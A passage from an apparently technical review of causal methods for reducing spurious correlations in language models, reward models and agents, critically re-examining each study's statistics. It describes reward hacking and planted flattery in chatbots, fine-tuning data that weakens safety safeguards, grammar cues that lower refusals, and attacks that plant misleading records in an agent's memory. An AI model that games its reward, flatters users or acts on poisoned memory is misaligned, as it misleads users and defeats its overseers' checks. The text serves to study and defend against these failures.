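*Towards Causal Deep Learning for Vulnerability Detection* (2023) tests causally trained models on code with changed variable names, changed API names (the names of library functions), or both. Overall, the causal models beat their ordinary counterparts on all three. The test sets appear to be the ones on which the ordinary models did worst. That would favour the causal models, because nobody searched for names that would fool those models. API names are also doubtful as spurious cues, because in the example above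 the call to `strcpy` makes the function unsafe.

*Unveiling Project-Specific Bias in Neural Code Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) addresses the confounding by project with a regulariser that uses logical relations among the training examples to counteract project-specific cues. On two program analysis tasks, it improved both accuracy on unfamiliar projects and robustness to attacks, without lowering accuracy on familiar ones. Both improvements would be expected if the same cues caused the poor accuracy and the vulnerability to attacks, but a generally better model would also show them.

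### Reward models and the search for a high score

A *reward model* is a language model that scores another model's answers. Developers train it on pairs of answers of which people preferred one, and the usual assumption is that

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). They then train a chatbot to write answers with high scores. Preference data can contain spurious cues too. If people tend to prefer longer answers, the reward model may learn to reward length itself, and the chatbot will learn to be long-winded. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. It resembles an adversarial attack, because the chatbot's training searches for whatever raises the score, although nobody intends any harm.

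Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, want the score to stay the same when only a spurious factor Z, such as length, changes. If T(z) is the question and answer as they would have been with Z = z, the condition is r(T(z)) = r(T(z′)) for all z and z′. But it is hard to write a 50-word version of a 100-word answer that differs in nothing except length. They therefore make no copies and use a consequence of the condition instead. According to their causal graph, a score that meets the condition must be statistically independent of Z. They sort the answers into bins by length and penalise differences between the bins:

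L = −E[log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))] + λ Σ MMD(P_m, P_m′)

The first term is the usual loss for a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l. P_m is the distribution of scores in bin m, the sum runs over pairs of bins, and MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) measures how far apart two distributions are.

Independence is a weaker condition than invariance. Suppose half of all questions are about maths and half are small talk. In maths, short answers score 0 and long answers score 1, and in small talk the scores are reversed. The short and long bins then contain equal numbers of zeros and ones, so the penalty is zero, yet lengthening any short answer into a long one changes its score. The penalty can also be too strict. If longer answers really are better on average, it removes a difference in score that should remain.

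Wang and colleagues tested for flattery with questions that included the user's own suggestion. They added "Yes, you are right." to the start of 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones. They then trained Llama-3 8B with different reward models and sampled 50 answers to each test question. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 answers contained the phrase for 92.67% of questions. The penalty reduced this to 62.64%, and a "conditional" version, which applies the penalty to preferred and rejected answers separately, reduced it to 19.78%.

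The drop is large, but the measure is generous, because a question stops counting if even one of its 50 answers lacks the phrase. The user's suggestion in these prompts was also always correct. The experiment therefore shows that the penalty reduces the use of a planted phrase, but not that it stops a chatbot from agreeing with falsehoods.

Neither penalty was better in every experiment. On film reviews where a topic such as music was correlated with positive labels, the ordinary reward model led to an average accuracy of about 74%. The unconditional penalty raised this to 88%, and the conditional one lowered it to about 59%. On restaurant reviews, the conditional penalty was usually slightly better. The causal graph justifies only the unconditional penalty, but the conditional one gave the best results on flattery. Wang and colleagues also tested length and discrimination, but none of their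 experiments reworded the inputs.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) divides the reward model's representation into two parts. It predicts preferences from one and trains the other to contain no information about the reward. It then tests how sensitive the resulting model is to length and flattery.

### Rewritten answers and reworded tests

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes Crome, a method that trains a reward model on edited copies of answers. Crome prompts a large language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to list five attributes that make an answer good, such as factual accuracy. Gemini then rewrites existing answers to make one attribute better or worse while changing as little else as possible. Crome trains the reward model to score the better version in each pair higher.

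For invariance, Crome changes the question instead of the answer. Take a long and a short explanation of photosynthesis, and pair both with a question about resetting a router. Neither is any use, so the reward model should score them equally, whatever their length or format. If Δ is the difference between the two scores, the loss for such a tie is

−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

The loss is smallest at Δ = 0, where it is 0.69, and rises to 1.13 at Δ = 2. The published formula has an extra minus sign, which would encourage large differences. One weakness is that a reward model could learn to score two answers equally whenever both are off topic, but still favour the longer one when both are relevant.

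The main test of robustness was reWordBench, which edits the answer pairs in RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. Some edits add quotation marks or a random Twitter handle, others paraphrase the text or add typos, and one adds the comment "# bad" after each line of the better program. The original data were not public, so Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt the test from its description. The table shows how often each reward model, built on Gemma-2-9B, ranked the better answer first. RRM is an earlier method that adds answers to other questions to the training data. A pairwise model reads both answers together, and a separate-score model rates them one at a time.

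| Type | Training | RewardBench (%) | reWordBench (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | Ordinary | 81.22 | 59.97 | 21.25 |
| | RRM | 82.54 | 64.68 | 17.86 |
| | Crome | 87.84 | 72.71 | 15.13 |
| Separate scores | Ordinary | 79.14 | 61.48 | 17.66 |
| | RRM | 83.46 | 65.69 | 17.77 |
| | Crome | 85.46 | 69.81 | 15.65 |

Crome did best on the reworded pairs, both with the pairwise model and with separate scores. But about half of its 12.7-point lead over ordinary training with the pairwise model, and about three quarters of its lead with separate scores, was already present on the unedited pairs. The rest of the lead came from losing less accuracy when the pairs were reworded, and only that part concerns robustness. On new pairs from the training source, Crome was about half a point less accurate than ordinary training, so it helped only on unfamiliar data.

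The test does not separate reliance on spurious cues from other weaknesses. A model misled by "# bad" relies on a cue. But another edit encodes the question by shifting every letter along the alphabet, and a model that fails on it may just be unable to decode the question. The edits are also fixed in advance, not tailored to a particular model's mistakes.

*Best-of-N* sampling is closer to a search. A chatbot writes N answers, and the reward model picks one. For harmful requests, as N went from 2 to 32, the share of harmful picks rose from 32.8% to 42.1% under ordinary training and more slowly, from 32.2% to 39.4%, with Crome. Refusals of harmless requests were about as common as before.

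### Prompts that differ only in race or gender

The same idea can apply to the chatbot itself. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in the race or gender mentioned. Following a policy developed with experts, they labelled each pair by whether the difference matters for a correct answer. A user's sex can matter for medical advice but seldom matters for help with a cover letter. They trained for consistency only on pairs where the difference should not matter.

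Requiring identical wording would penalise harmless changes such as "she" for "he". Demir and colleagues therefore compare scores from a reward model, but the one they used is itself biased. It gave the same response a higher score when the prompt mentioned a white person or a man. If it added one point to every answer to the man's prompt, two equally good sets of answers would appear to differ by a point, and training to close that gap would make them unequal in quality.

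Their solution is to score both sets under the same prompt. Let x and x′ be the two prompts, y and y′ the answers to them, and τ a rule that swaps the words for race or gender. The loss is

½ (E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y′))])² + ½ (E[r(x′, y′)] − E[r(x′, τ(y))])²

The extra point now applies to both averages in a bracket, so it cancels out. Equal averages still do not guarantee similar answers, because a warm answer and a blunt one can earn the same score.

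Demir and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning raised overall quality but widened the differences in quality between groups. Their methods reduced these differences without lowering overall quality, and the models still adapted their answers where race or gender was relevant. The study tested fairness rather than resistance to attack, but it shows a practical use for causal reasoning. Someone still has to decide which edits should leave the answer unchanged, since this can't be determined from the two prompts alone.

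### Whether the edits have to be causal

In practice, most of these methods are data augmentation with a causal rule for choosing the edits. The rule is useful if causal edits work better than the same number of other edits, made by the same editor and used with the same loss. For text, C2L comes closest to making this comparison.

Srivastava and colleagues compare two methods of training reward models, Crome and RRM. RRM does not target any particular attribute and produces a training set of similar size. On reWordBench, Crome led RRM by 8.0 points for the pairwise model and 4.1 points for the model that scores answers separately. But Crome also trains on answers rewritten by Gemini, a strong language model, and RRM does not. When they replaced Gemini with the smaller Gemma-3-27B, the pairwise lead shrank from 8.0 to 3.2 points, so more than half of it depended on which model did the rewriting.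 They take the remaining lead as a sign that the causal method contributes something beyond the knowledge of the model that writes the edits. That is possible, but Gemma-3-27B is still three times the size of the reward model it helped to train.

The second comparison keeps the rewritten answers and varies the ties. Every kind of tie gave better results than training without ties. Pairing the tied answers with an unrelated question worked best on RewardBench. On reWordBench, the best ties came from rewriting the worse answer until its content matched the better one. Plain paraphrases, the usual form of augmentation, were not the best on either test. This suggests that the design of the copies matters, although the best design depends on the test.

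Srivastava and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified setting, training on causal edits recovers the true reward with an error that grows only slowly with the number of spurious attributes. The proof assumes that the edits are perfect and that changing a causal attribute never changes a spurious one. Their explanation of the ties contradicts the second assumption, since they point out that making an answer clearer can also change its length.

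A direct test would be to have Gemini make answers better or worse without naming any attributes, then train a model on the same number of pairs. If Crome still did better on reworded answers, the advantage would be due to the list of causal attributes.

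## Sentence patterns and causal post-training in large language models

Apart from some work on reward models, researchers have tested most causal methods on classifiers about the size of BERT. Generative models with billions of parameters are trained on far more text, so they might depend less on accidental patterns in any one dataset. But they also go through several rounds of further training, and each round can introduce new patterns of this kind. Recent studies find that these larger models still make errors that seem to come from such patterns. Most tests of causal remedies for these models use data that differs from the training distribution rather than adversarial attacks.

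### Sentence patterns that stand for a subject

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) study a cue in grammar rather than vocabulary. This cue, the *syntactic template*, is a sequence of parts of speech that occurs often in the training data. If questions about countries usually follow the pattern of "Where is Paris located?", a model can learn to treat the pattern itself as a sign that the answer is a country. One model answered "France" even to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has a similar pattern but no meaning.

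A template τ is spuriously predictive in a subject area d when it is much more common there than in the data as a whole:

p(τ | d) ≫ p(τ)

The logarithm of the ratio between the two sides is the pointwise mutual information between the template and the subject. Researchers used the same measure between words and labels to find give-away words in SNLI.

To separate the template from the meaning, Shaib and colleagues write each prompt in five versions:

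| Version | Example | Keeps the pattern | Keeps the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Where is Paris located? | Yes | Yes |
| Synonyms | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | Yes | Yes |
| Antonyms | Where is Paris undefined? | Yes | No |
| Random words | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | Yes | No |
| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | No | Yes |

They also combine a fact from one subject with the template of another. A model that relies on templates should lose accuracy on these combinations.

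A controlled test used 21,606 training examples built from Wikipedia facts, with a different template for each type of fact, such as a person's birthplace or a film's genre. Open OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters were then fine-tuned on these examples. The table shows their percentage accuracy with the fact's own template and with another subject's template.

| Version | 1 billion: own / other | 7 billion: own / other | 13 billion: own / other |
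|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 93 / 42 | 92 / 51 | 94 / 40 |
| Synonyms | 91 / 40 | 91 / 43 | 93 / 42 |
| Antonyms | 90 / 41 | 90 / 49 | 93 / 56 |
| Random words | 24 / 25 | 22 / 27 | 13 / 24 |
| Paraphrase | 53 / 44 | 75 / 63 | 84 / 50 |

In the first three rows, the wrong template lowered accuracy by 37 to 54 points, and the largest model was no more robust than the smallest. Antonyms made almost no difference when the template was right, so the models' answers depended little on what those words meant.

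The row for random words complicates this account, because accuracy was at most 24% even though those prompts have the right sequence of parts of speech. A model that relied on grammar alone would have scored as well on them as on the prompts with synonyms, so these models must also have used some of the words. The answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" is therefore not typical of this experiment.

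The design also gave the models few clues to a prompt's subject besides its grammar. To avoid other hints, Shaib and colleagues wrote sentences that state only that two things are related. For example, a person has a birthplace, a citizenship and an occupation, and only the template shows which one the model should supply. The experiment therefore shows that large models can learn to infer the subject from the grammar, but not that they would still do so if the words also made the subject clear.

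### The same test on finished models

Shaib and colleagues then tested models that other developers had already trained, using tasks from FlanV2, a training collection that presents each task in a fixed set of templates. They could not see which templates a closed model had learned to link with a task, so they inferred this from the model's answers. They counted a template as familiar for an example if the model answered that example correctly with it, and as foreign otherwise. The table shows accuracy after they replaced words in the templates with synonyms.

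| Model | Sentiment of tweets: familiar / foreign (%) | Sentence pairs: familiar / foreign (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 85 / 48 | 61 / 46 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 33 / 33 | 84 / 81 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 / 44 | 53 / 22 |
| GPT-4o | 69 / 36 | 44 / 21 |

The gaps are large for every model except Llama-4-Maverick, but the way the templates were sorted creates part of them. A model may fail with some templates simply because their instructions are confusing. Those templates are then counted as foreign, and they will probably still be confusing after a few synonym swaps, so the model would show a gap even if it had never linked grammar to a subject. For OLMo-2, whose training data are public, sorting the templates by how often they occur with each task would avoid this problem.

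The samples also seem to be tiny, since the published figures for Llama-4-Maverick and GPT-4o-mini on tweets are consistent with groups of six to nine prompts. Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative because they could not confirm that these models were trained on FlanV2. They tested no reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, and GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these gaps may be larger or smaller in the strongest models of late 2026.

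Shaib and colleagues also report that links between grammar and subject can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

### Direct and indirect effects of fine-tuning data

In *Accidental Vulnerability*, Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025) ask which properties of a fine-tuning dataset make a model easier to attack. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B separately on six datasets and measured how often attacks got past each model's safeguards. The average success rate was 18.8% for the original model, between 20.0% and 21.7% after training on general instructions, engineering, law or cybersecurity, and 42.5% and 61.7% after training on two collections of harmful requests with compliant answers. Scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed.

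Harmful data clearly weakened the safeguards, but the effect of the other datasets is much less certain. The published percentages are consistent with 80 test requests for each of three attacks, so the rise from 18.8% to 21.7% amounts to seven more successes in 240 attempts.

To explain the differences, Pandey and colleagues use *mediation analysis*, which splits a total effect according to the path it takes. Their graph has three variables:

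T → M → Y, T → Y

T is a property of the dataset, such as how toxic its prompts are. M is how much the model's internal representations shift during fine-tuning, and Y is the attacks' success rate. The direct effect is what remains when M is held fixed:

direct effect = E[Y | do(T = t, M = m)] − E[Y | do(T = t′, M = m)]

The indirect effect passes through M, and the two add up to the total effect. If toxic prompts weakened the safeguards only by shifting the representations, the direct effect would be zero. The main estimates are as follows:

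| Property of the dataset | Indirect | Direct | Total | p-value of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of prompts | 0.82 | 0.06 | 0.88 | 0.047 |
| Toxicity of responses | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.039 |
| Variety of words in responses | −0.89 | 0.12 | −0.77 | 0.045 |
| Positive tone of prompts | −0.59 | −0.01 | −0.60 | 0.047 |

Pandey and colleagues conclude that toxic prompts act through the shift in representations, while toxic responses act directly. But the direct effect of 0.84 has a p-value of 0.59, so it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They tested six properties, and each total effect has a p-value just below 0.05. None meets the threshold of about 0.008 that a standard correction for six tests would require.

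Six datasets are too few for this analysis. Pandey and colleagues chose the properties by their correlation with attack success, and the strongest correlation, 0.714, has a published p-value of 0.0009. That p-value matches a sample of 18, which comes from counting each dataset once for each of the three attacks. But three attacks on the same model provide only one observation of how its training data affected it. With a sample of six, the same correlation would have a p-value of about 0.11.

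The datasets also differ in too many ways to isolate a cause. The two harmful collections have more toxic prompts, longer responses and less varied wording than the general, engineering and legal data. They also train the model to comply with harmful requests, which could explain the whole result. Any property that separates these two collections from the rest will appear to have an effect. A better experiment would change one property at a time in otherwise identical harmless data.

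The study therefore gives good evidence that harmful training data weaken safeguards, but little evidence about which property of the data is responsible. It also does not measure whether the models came to rely on a spurious cue.

### Replacing events with letters

In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, Gui and Ji (2025) study questions whose answers depend only on logic. If a question states that a husband sets an alarm under certain conditions, the answer should stay the same when the alarm is replaced with something else. But a model that has often seen smoking and lung cancer together may rely on that association instead of the conditions in the question. Their method, CAPT, hides the events from the model.

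It assumes this causal graph:

E → X ← S → Y

In the graph, E stands for the events, S for the logical structure, X for the question and Y for the answer with its reasoning. The graph has the same shape as Zhang and colleagues' graph for images, with events in place of style and logic in place of content. Gui and Ji add a hidden variable that links events to answers and represents the associations a model learned in pretraining.

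From the graph they derive

P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | s) P(s | X) P(e | X, s)

where the sum runs over all events e and structures s. They blame the last factor for the bias. But for any given s, the probabilities of all possible events add up to one, so that factor disappears from the sum. If the question states its logic completely, a model that had learned these probabilities correctly would ignore the events. The bias must therefore come from imperfect learning, which only the hidden variable represents.

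In practice, the method works as follows:

1. GPT-4o-mini, guided by two or three worked examples, finds the events in each training question and replaces them with numbered placeholders.
2. A program checks that every mention of an event has its placeholder, and repeats the first step if not.
3. The program replaces the placeholders with random capital letters, so that no letter becomes linked to an answer.
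4. The model trains on the rewritten questions, usually with the reasoning steps as well as the answers.
5. Test questions go through the same rewriting before the model sees them.

Gui and Ji used two sets of yes-or-no questions: PrOntoQA, which tests logical deduction, and CLadder, which tests causal reasoning. Each has an ordinary version, a version with events swapped to defy common sense, and a version with random strings as names. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4o answered 85.0% of ordinary PrOntoQA questions correctly but only 67.0% of those that defied common sense. This is better evidence for the diagnosis in a large model than the template results, because the logic of the questions is unchanged and only the associations are misleading. When GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning first, the gap narrowed, with scores of 86.5% and 80.3%. On CLadder it scored about 56% on all three versions, which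 is too close to guessing to reveal much.

The next table shows accuracy in per cent for Qwen2.5-3B, a model with three billion parameters, after training with reasoning steps.

| Questions | Training data | Method | Ordinary | Defying common sense | Random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | 100 examples | Ordinary fine-tuning | 99.5 | 70.8 | 79.0 |
| | | CAPT | 87.5 | 82.5 | 81.0 |
| | 90% of the data | Ordinary fine-tuning | 100.0 | 74.0 | 83.8 |
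| | | CAPT | 99.5 | 93.0 | 96.8 |
| CLadder | 100 examples | Ordinary fine-tuning | 68.0 | 68.9 | 62.7 |
| | | CAPT | 76.0 | 78.0 | 69.4 |
| | 90% of the data | Ordinary fine-tuning | 95.4 | 95.7 | 88.1 |
| | | CAPT | 93.1 | 94.6 | 88.6 |

On PrOntoQA questions that defied common sense, CAPT gained 12 points with 100 examples and 19 points with most of the data. Ordinary fine-tuning improved by only about three points with the larger training set, so more data of the same kind did not solve the problem. With 100 examples, CAPT lost 12 points on ordinary questions, although Gui and Ji write that such losses stay within 3%. On CLadder, CAPT helped when data were scarce but had no clear benefit when there was plenty.

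These gains do not show that training made the model less reliant on events, because in the fifth step GPT-4o-mini removes the misleading names from every test question, so the smaller model never receives them. Training on the lettered questions and testing on unedited ones could show whether the training itself helps. The method also requires knowing that the events are irrelevant. They are irrelevant in a logic puzzle, but a medical question loses essential information if a letter replaces "chest pain".

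Gui and Ji tested CAPT only on shifted data, not under attack. For example, an attacker might describe the same event in two ways so that the rewriting step treats it as two events.

A later result makes CLadder look less useful for comparing causal methods. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Causal Reasoning*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) used 25,368 examples to train models to write out a causal graph before answering. Their method reached 95.3% on CLadder, slightly above the human score of 94.8%, but ordinary fine-tuning had already reached about that level on two of Gui and Ji's three versions.

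### Choosing which parts of the model to update

CAPT changes the questions and then trains the model in the usual way. *Boosting Resilience of Large Language Models through Causality-Driven Robust Optimization*, presented at NeurIPS 2025, instead proposes updating only the parts of a model that respond to causal relationships. Its method, CdRO, creates counterfactual variants and paraphrases of each training example. It then compares how the model's parameter matrices change when the model trains on the originals, the variants, and the paraphrases.

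The reasoning is presumably that a component that tracks causes should react to a counterfactual edit but not to a paraphrase. A small logistic regression uses these comparisons to classify matrices as causal or not, and the classification is updated throughout training. Reinforcement learning then updates the matrices classified as causal, with a reward for both generalisation and robustness. Leaving the others unchanged is meant to preserve what the model learned in pretraining.

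The abstract reports less dependence on spurious associations and fewer hallucinations (invented facts) across twelve models, but it doesn't mention any tests under adversarial attack. A useful baseline would update the same number of randomly chosen matrices. Penalising changes to pretrained weights already reduced RoBERTa's reliance on word overlap, so updating fewer weights could help even if the matrices were chosen without regard to causes.

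Newer work also intervenes inside the model. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) aims to remove the correlations that fine-tuning introduces without removing the underlying factors, and reports better results than earlier methods on real fine-tuning tasks. *SWEET* (November 2026) proposes editing a model's weights so that its reasoning relies less on spurious features.

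### Whether further training adds or removes cues

Fine-tuning can make a model worse at questions where surface similarity is misleading. *CausalFlip* (2026) pairs similarly worded questions with opposite answers. Standard fine-tuning lowered the score of PowerMoE-3B, a three-billion-parameter model from IBM, on these questions. Prompt-based fine-tuning similarly increased RoBERTa's reliance on word overlap.

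Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning makes language models rely less on spurious features. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) finds that rewarding models for answers that a program can verify reduces spurious features in their reasoning, and that the causal structure of the reasoning improves as training continues. *CARE* (2026) claims that rewarding only the final answer reinforces keyword matching. As proof, it reports that adding irrelevant symptoms and noise to medical exam questions lowered performance by 13.3% for a fine-tuned model and by 15.3% for one trained with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, but a difference of two points is weak support for that claim. The two papers also measure different things, since *Correlation or Causation* analyses the models' reasoning and *CARE* tests their answers.

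*CARE*'s own method, which also rewards agreement between the decision and its stated reasons, limited the drop to 3.8%. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Causally-Enhanced Reinforcement Policy Optimization*, similarly reward a coherent path from the question through the reasoning to the answer. They report that accuracy rose by an average of 5.49% on four datasets, and that results also improved on lightly edited questions and on questions that swap correlation for causation. Both papers suggest that rewarding the reasoning helps when questions change, but their results don't show whether it would still help if an attacker searched for the most damaging change.

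### Keywords in small specialised models

Many companies still use small models fine-tuned for a single task. In *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, Chen and Besenk (2026) tested such models, with 66 million to 500 million parameters, on film reviews, news topics and software issue reports. They estimated how much each word influenced a prediction, had a language model remove or weaken the most influential word, and checked automatically that the text still read naturally and kept its meaning.

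Some of the errors point to spurious cues. Removing "(AFP)", the name of a news agency, from a headline about European shares changed the predicted topic. Removing the word "bug" from an issue report often changed the prediction, even when the rest of the report clearly described an error. Unlike the agency's name, which reveals little about a story's topic, "bug" is a legitimate sign of a bug report.

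Verified errors were much rarer than changed answers. Deleting the most influential word from film reviews changed DistilBERT's answer in 17.6% of cases, but the deletion both changed the answer and passed the checks in only 1.7%. On average, weakening the most influential word produced a verified error in 4.6% of cases, compared with 3.9% for a random word, so knowing which words the model relied on helped only slightly. Chen and Besenk note that the findings may not apply to larger generative models.

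### Agents that reuse past attempts

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps, for example by operating a website. Many agents store records of earlier attempts and retrieve similar ones later. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) argues that this memory gives spurious correlations a new way to persist. A misleading cue ordinarily disappears when the conversation ends, but an agent can store it, act on it later and then store the result as further evidence.

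When an agent that does simulated household chores is asked to heat food, it retrieves past attempts that mention a microwave, and going to the microwave is also the right action. The type of task is a confounder because it affects both what the agent retrieves and which action is right. The agent may learn to go to the microwave whenever a retrieved record mentions one, even if the current task requires something else. A hidden variable, such as a user's unstated preference, can also be a confounder. Selective storage causes a third kind of error. If an agent keeps only successful attempts, irrelevant details can become correlated with success in its records.

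The study tested four memory systems with three language models, including Llama-4-Maverick. Memory improved performance on ordinary tasks. In simulated science experiments, for instance, G-Memory raised Llama-4-Maverick's accuracy from 52.7% to 71.8%. But agents with memory also acted on spurious patterns much more often than agents without it, because a system that is good at finding similar records also finds misleading ones.

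The proposed remedy, CAMEL, changes how the agent stores and retrieves records. Each record has a vector h that represents its content. CAMEL subtracts the average vector μ of the records from the same step:

h̃ = h − μ

Features the records share, such as the room the agent was in, should largely cancel out. But when a step has only one or two records, the average also contains much of their individual content. To counter selective storage, CAMEL chooses what to keep by how new it is, not by whether the attempt succeeded. At retrieval, it ranks records lower if their relevance depends on features that vary mainly between steps.

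The table shows results for G-Memory with Llama-4-Maverick, before and after adding CAMEL. The last three columns give the percentage of cases in which the agent followed a spurious pattern.

| Task | Accuracy (%) | Observed confounder | Hidden confounder | Selective storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household chores | 83.4 → 91.0 | 41.9 → 22.9 | 57.6 → 38.3 | 34.2 → 15.8 |
| Science experiments | 71.8 → 79.4 | 35.3 → 16.3 | 63.4 → 44.1 | 48.7 → 30.3 |
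| Long conversations | 52.4 → 68.0 | 67.8 → 46.8 | 39.5 → 20.2 | 56.3 → 37.9 |
| Online shopping | 62.7 → 70.3 | 43.6 → 24.6 | 58.4 → 39.1 | 37.1 → 18.7 |

The improvements are large but strangely uniform. The reduction is exactly 19.3 points in all four tasks for hidden confounders, and exactly 18.4 points in all four for selective storage. Each figure is an average of six runs, and results in this study often varied by several points between runs. Separate experiments would hardly ever agree to a tenth of a point under those conditions, so the numbers need an explanation or an independent replication before anyone relies on them.

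Unlike CAPT, CAMEL was also tested against adaptive attacks, in which attackers who knew how it worked planted misleading records in the agent's memory. Accuracy fell but stayed above that of an agent without memory. The most damaging attacks either spread their evidence over many steps, so that no single average captured it, or imitated the links between genuine records, which CAMEL does not change.
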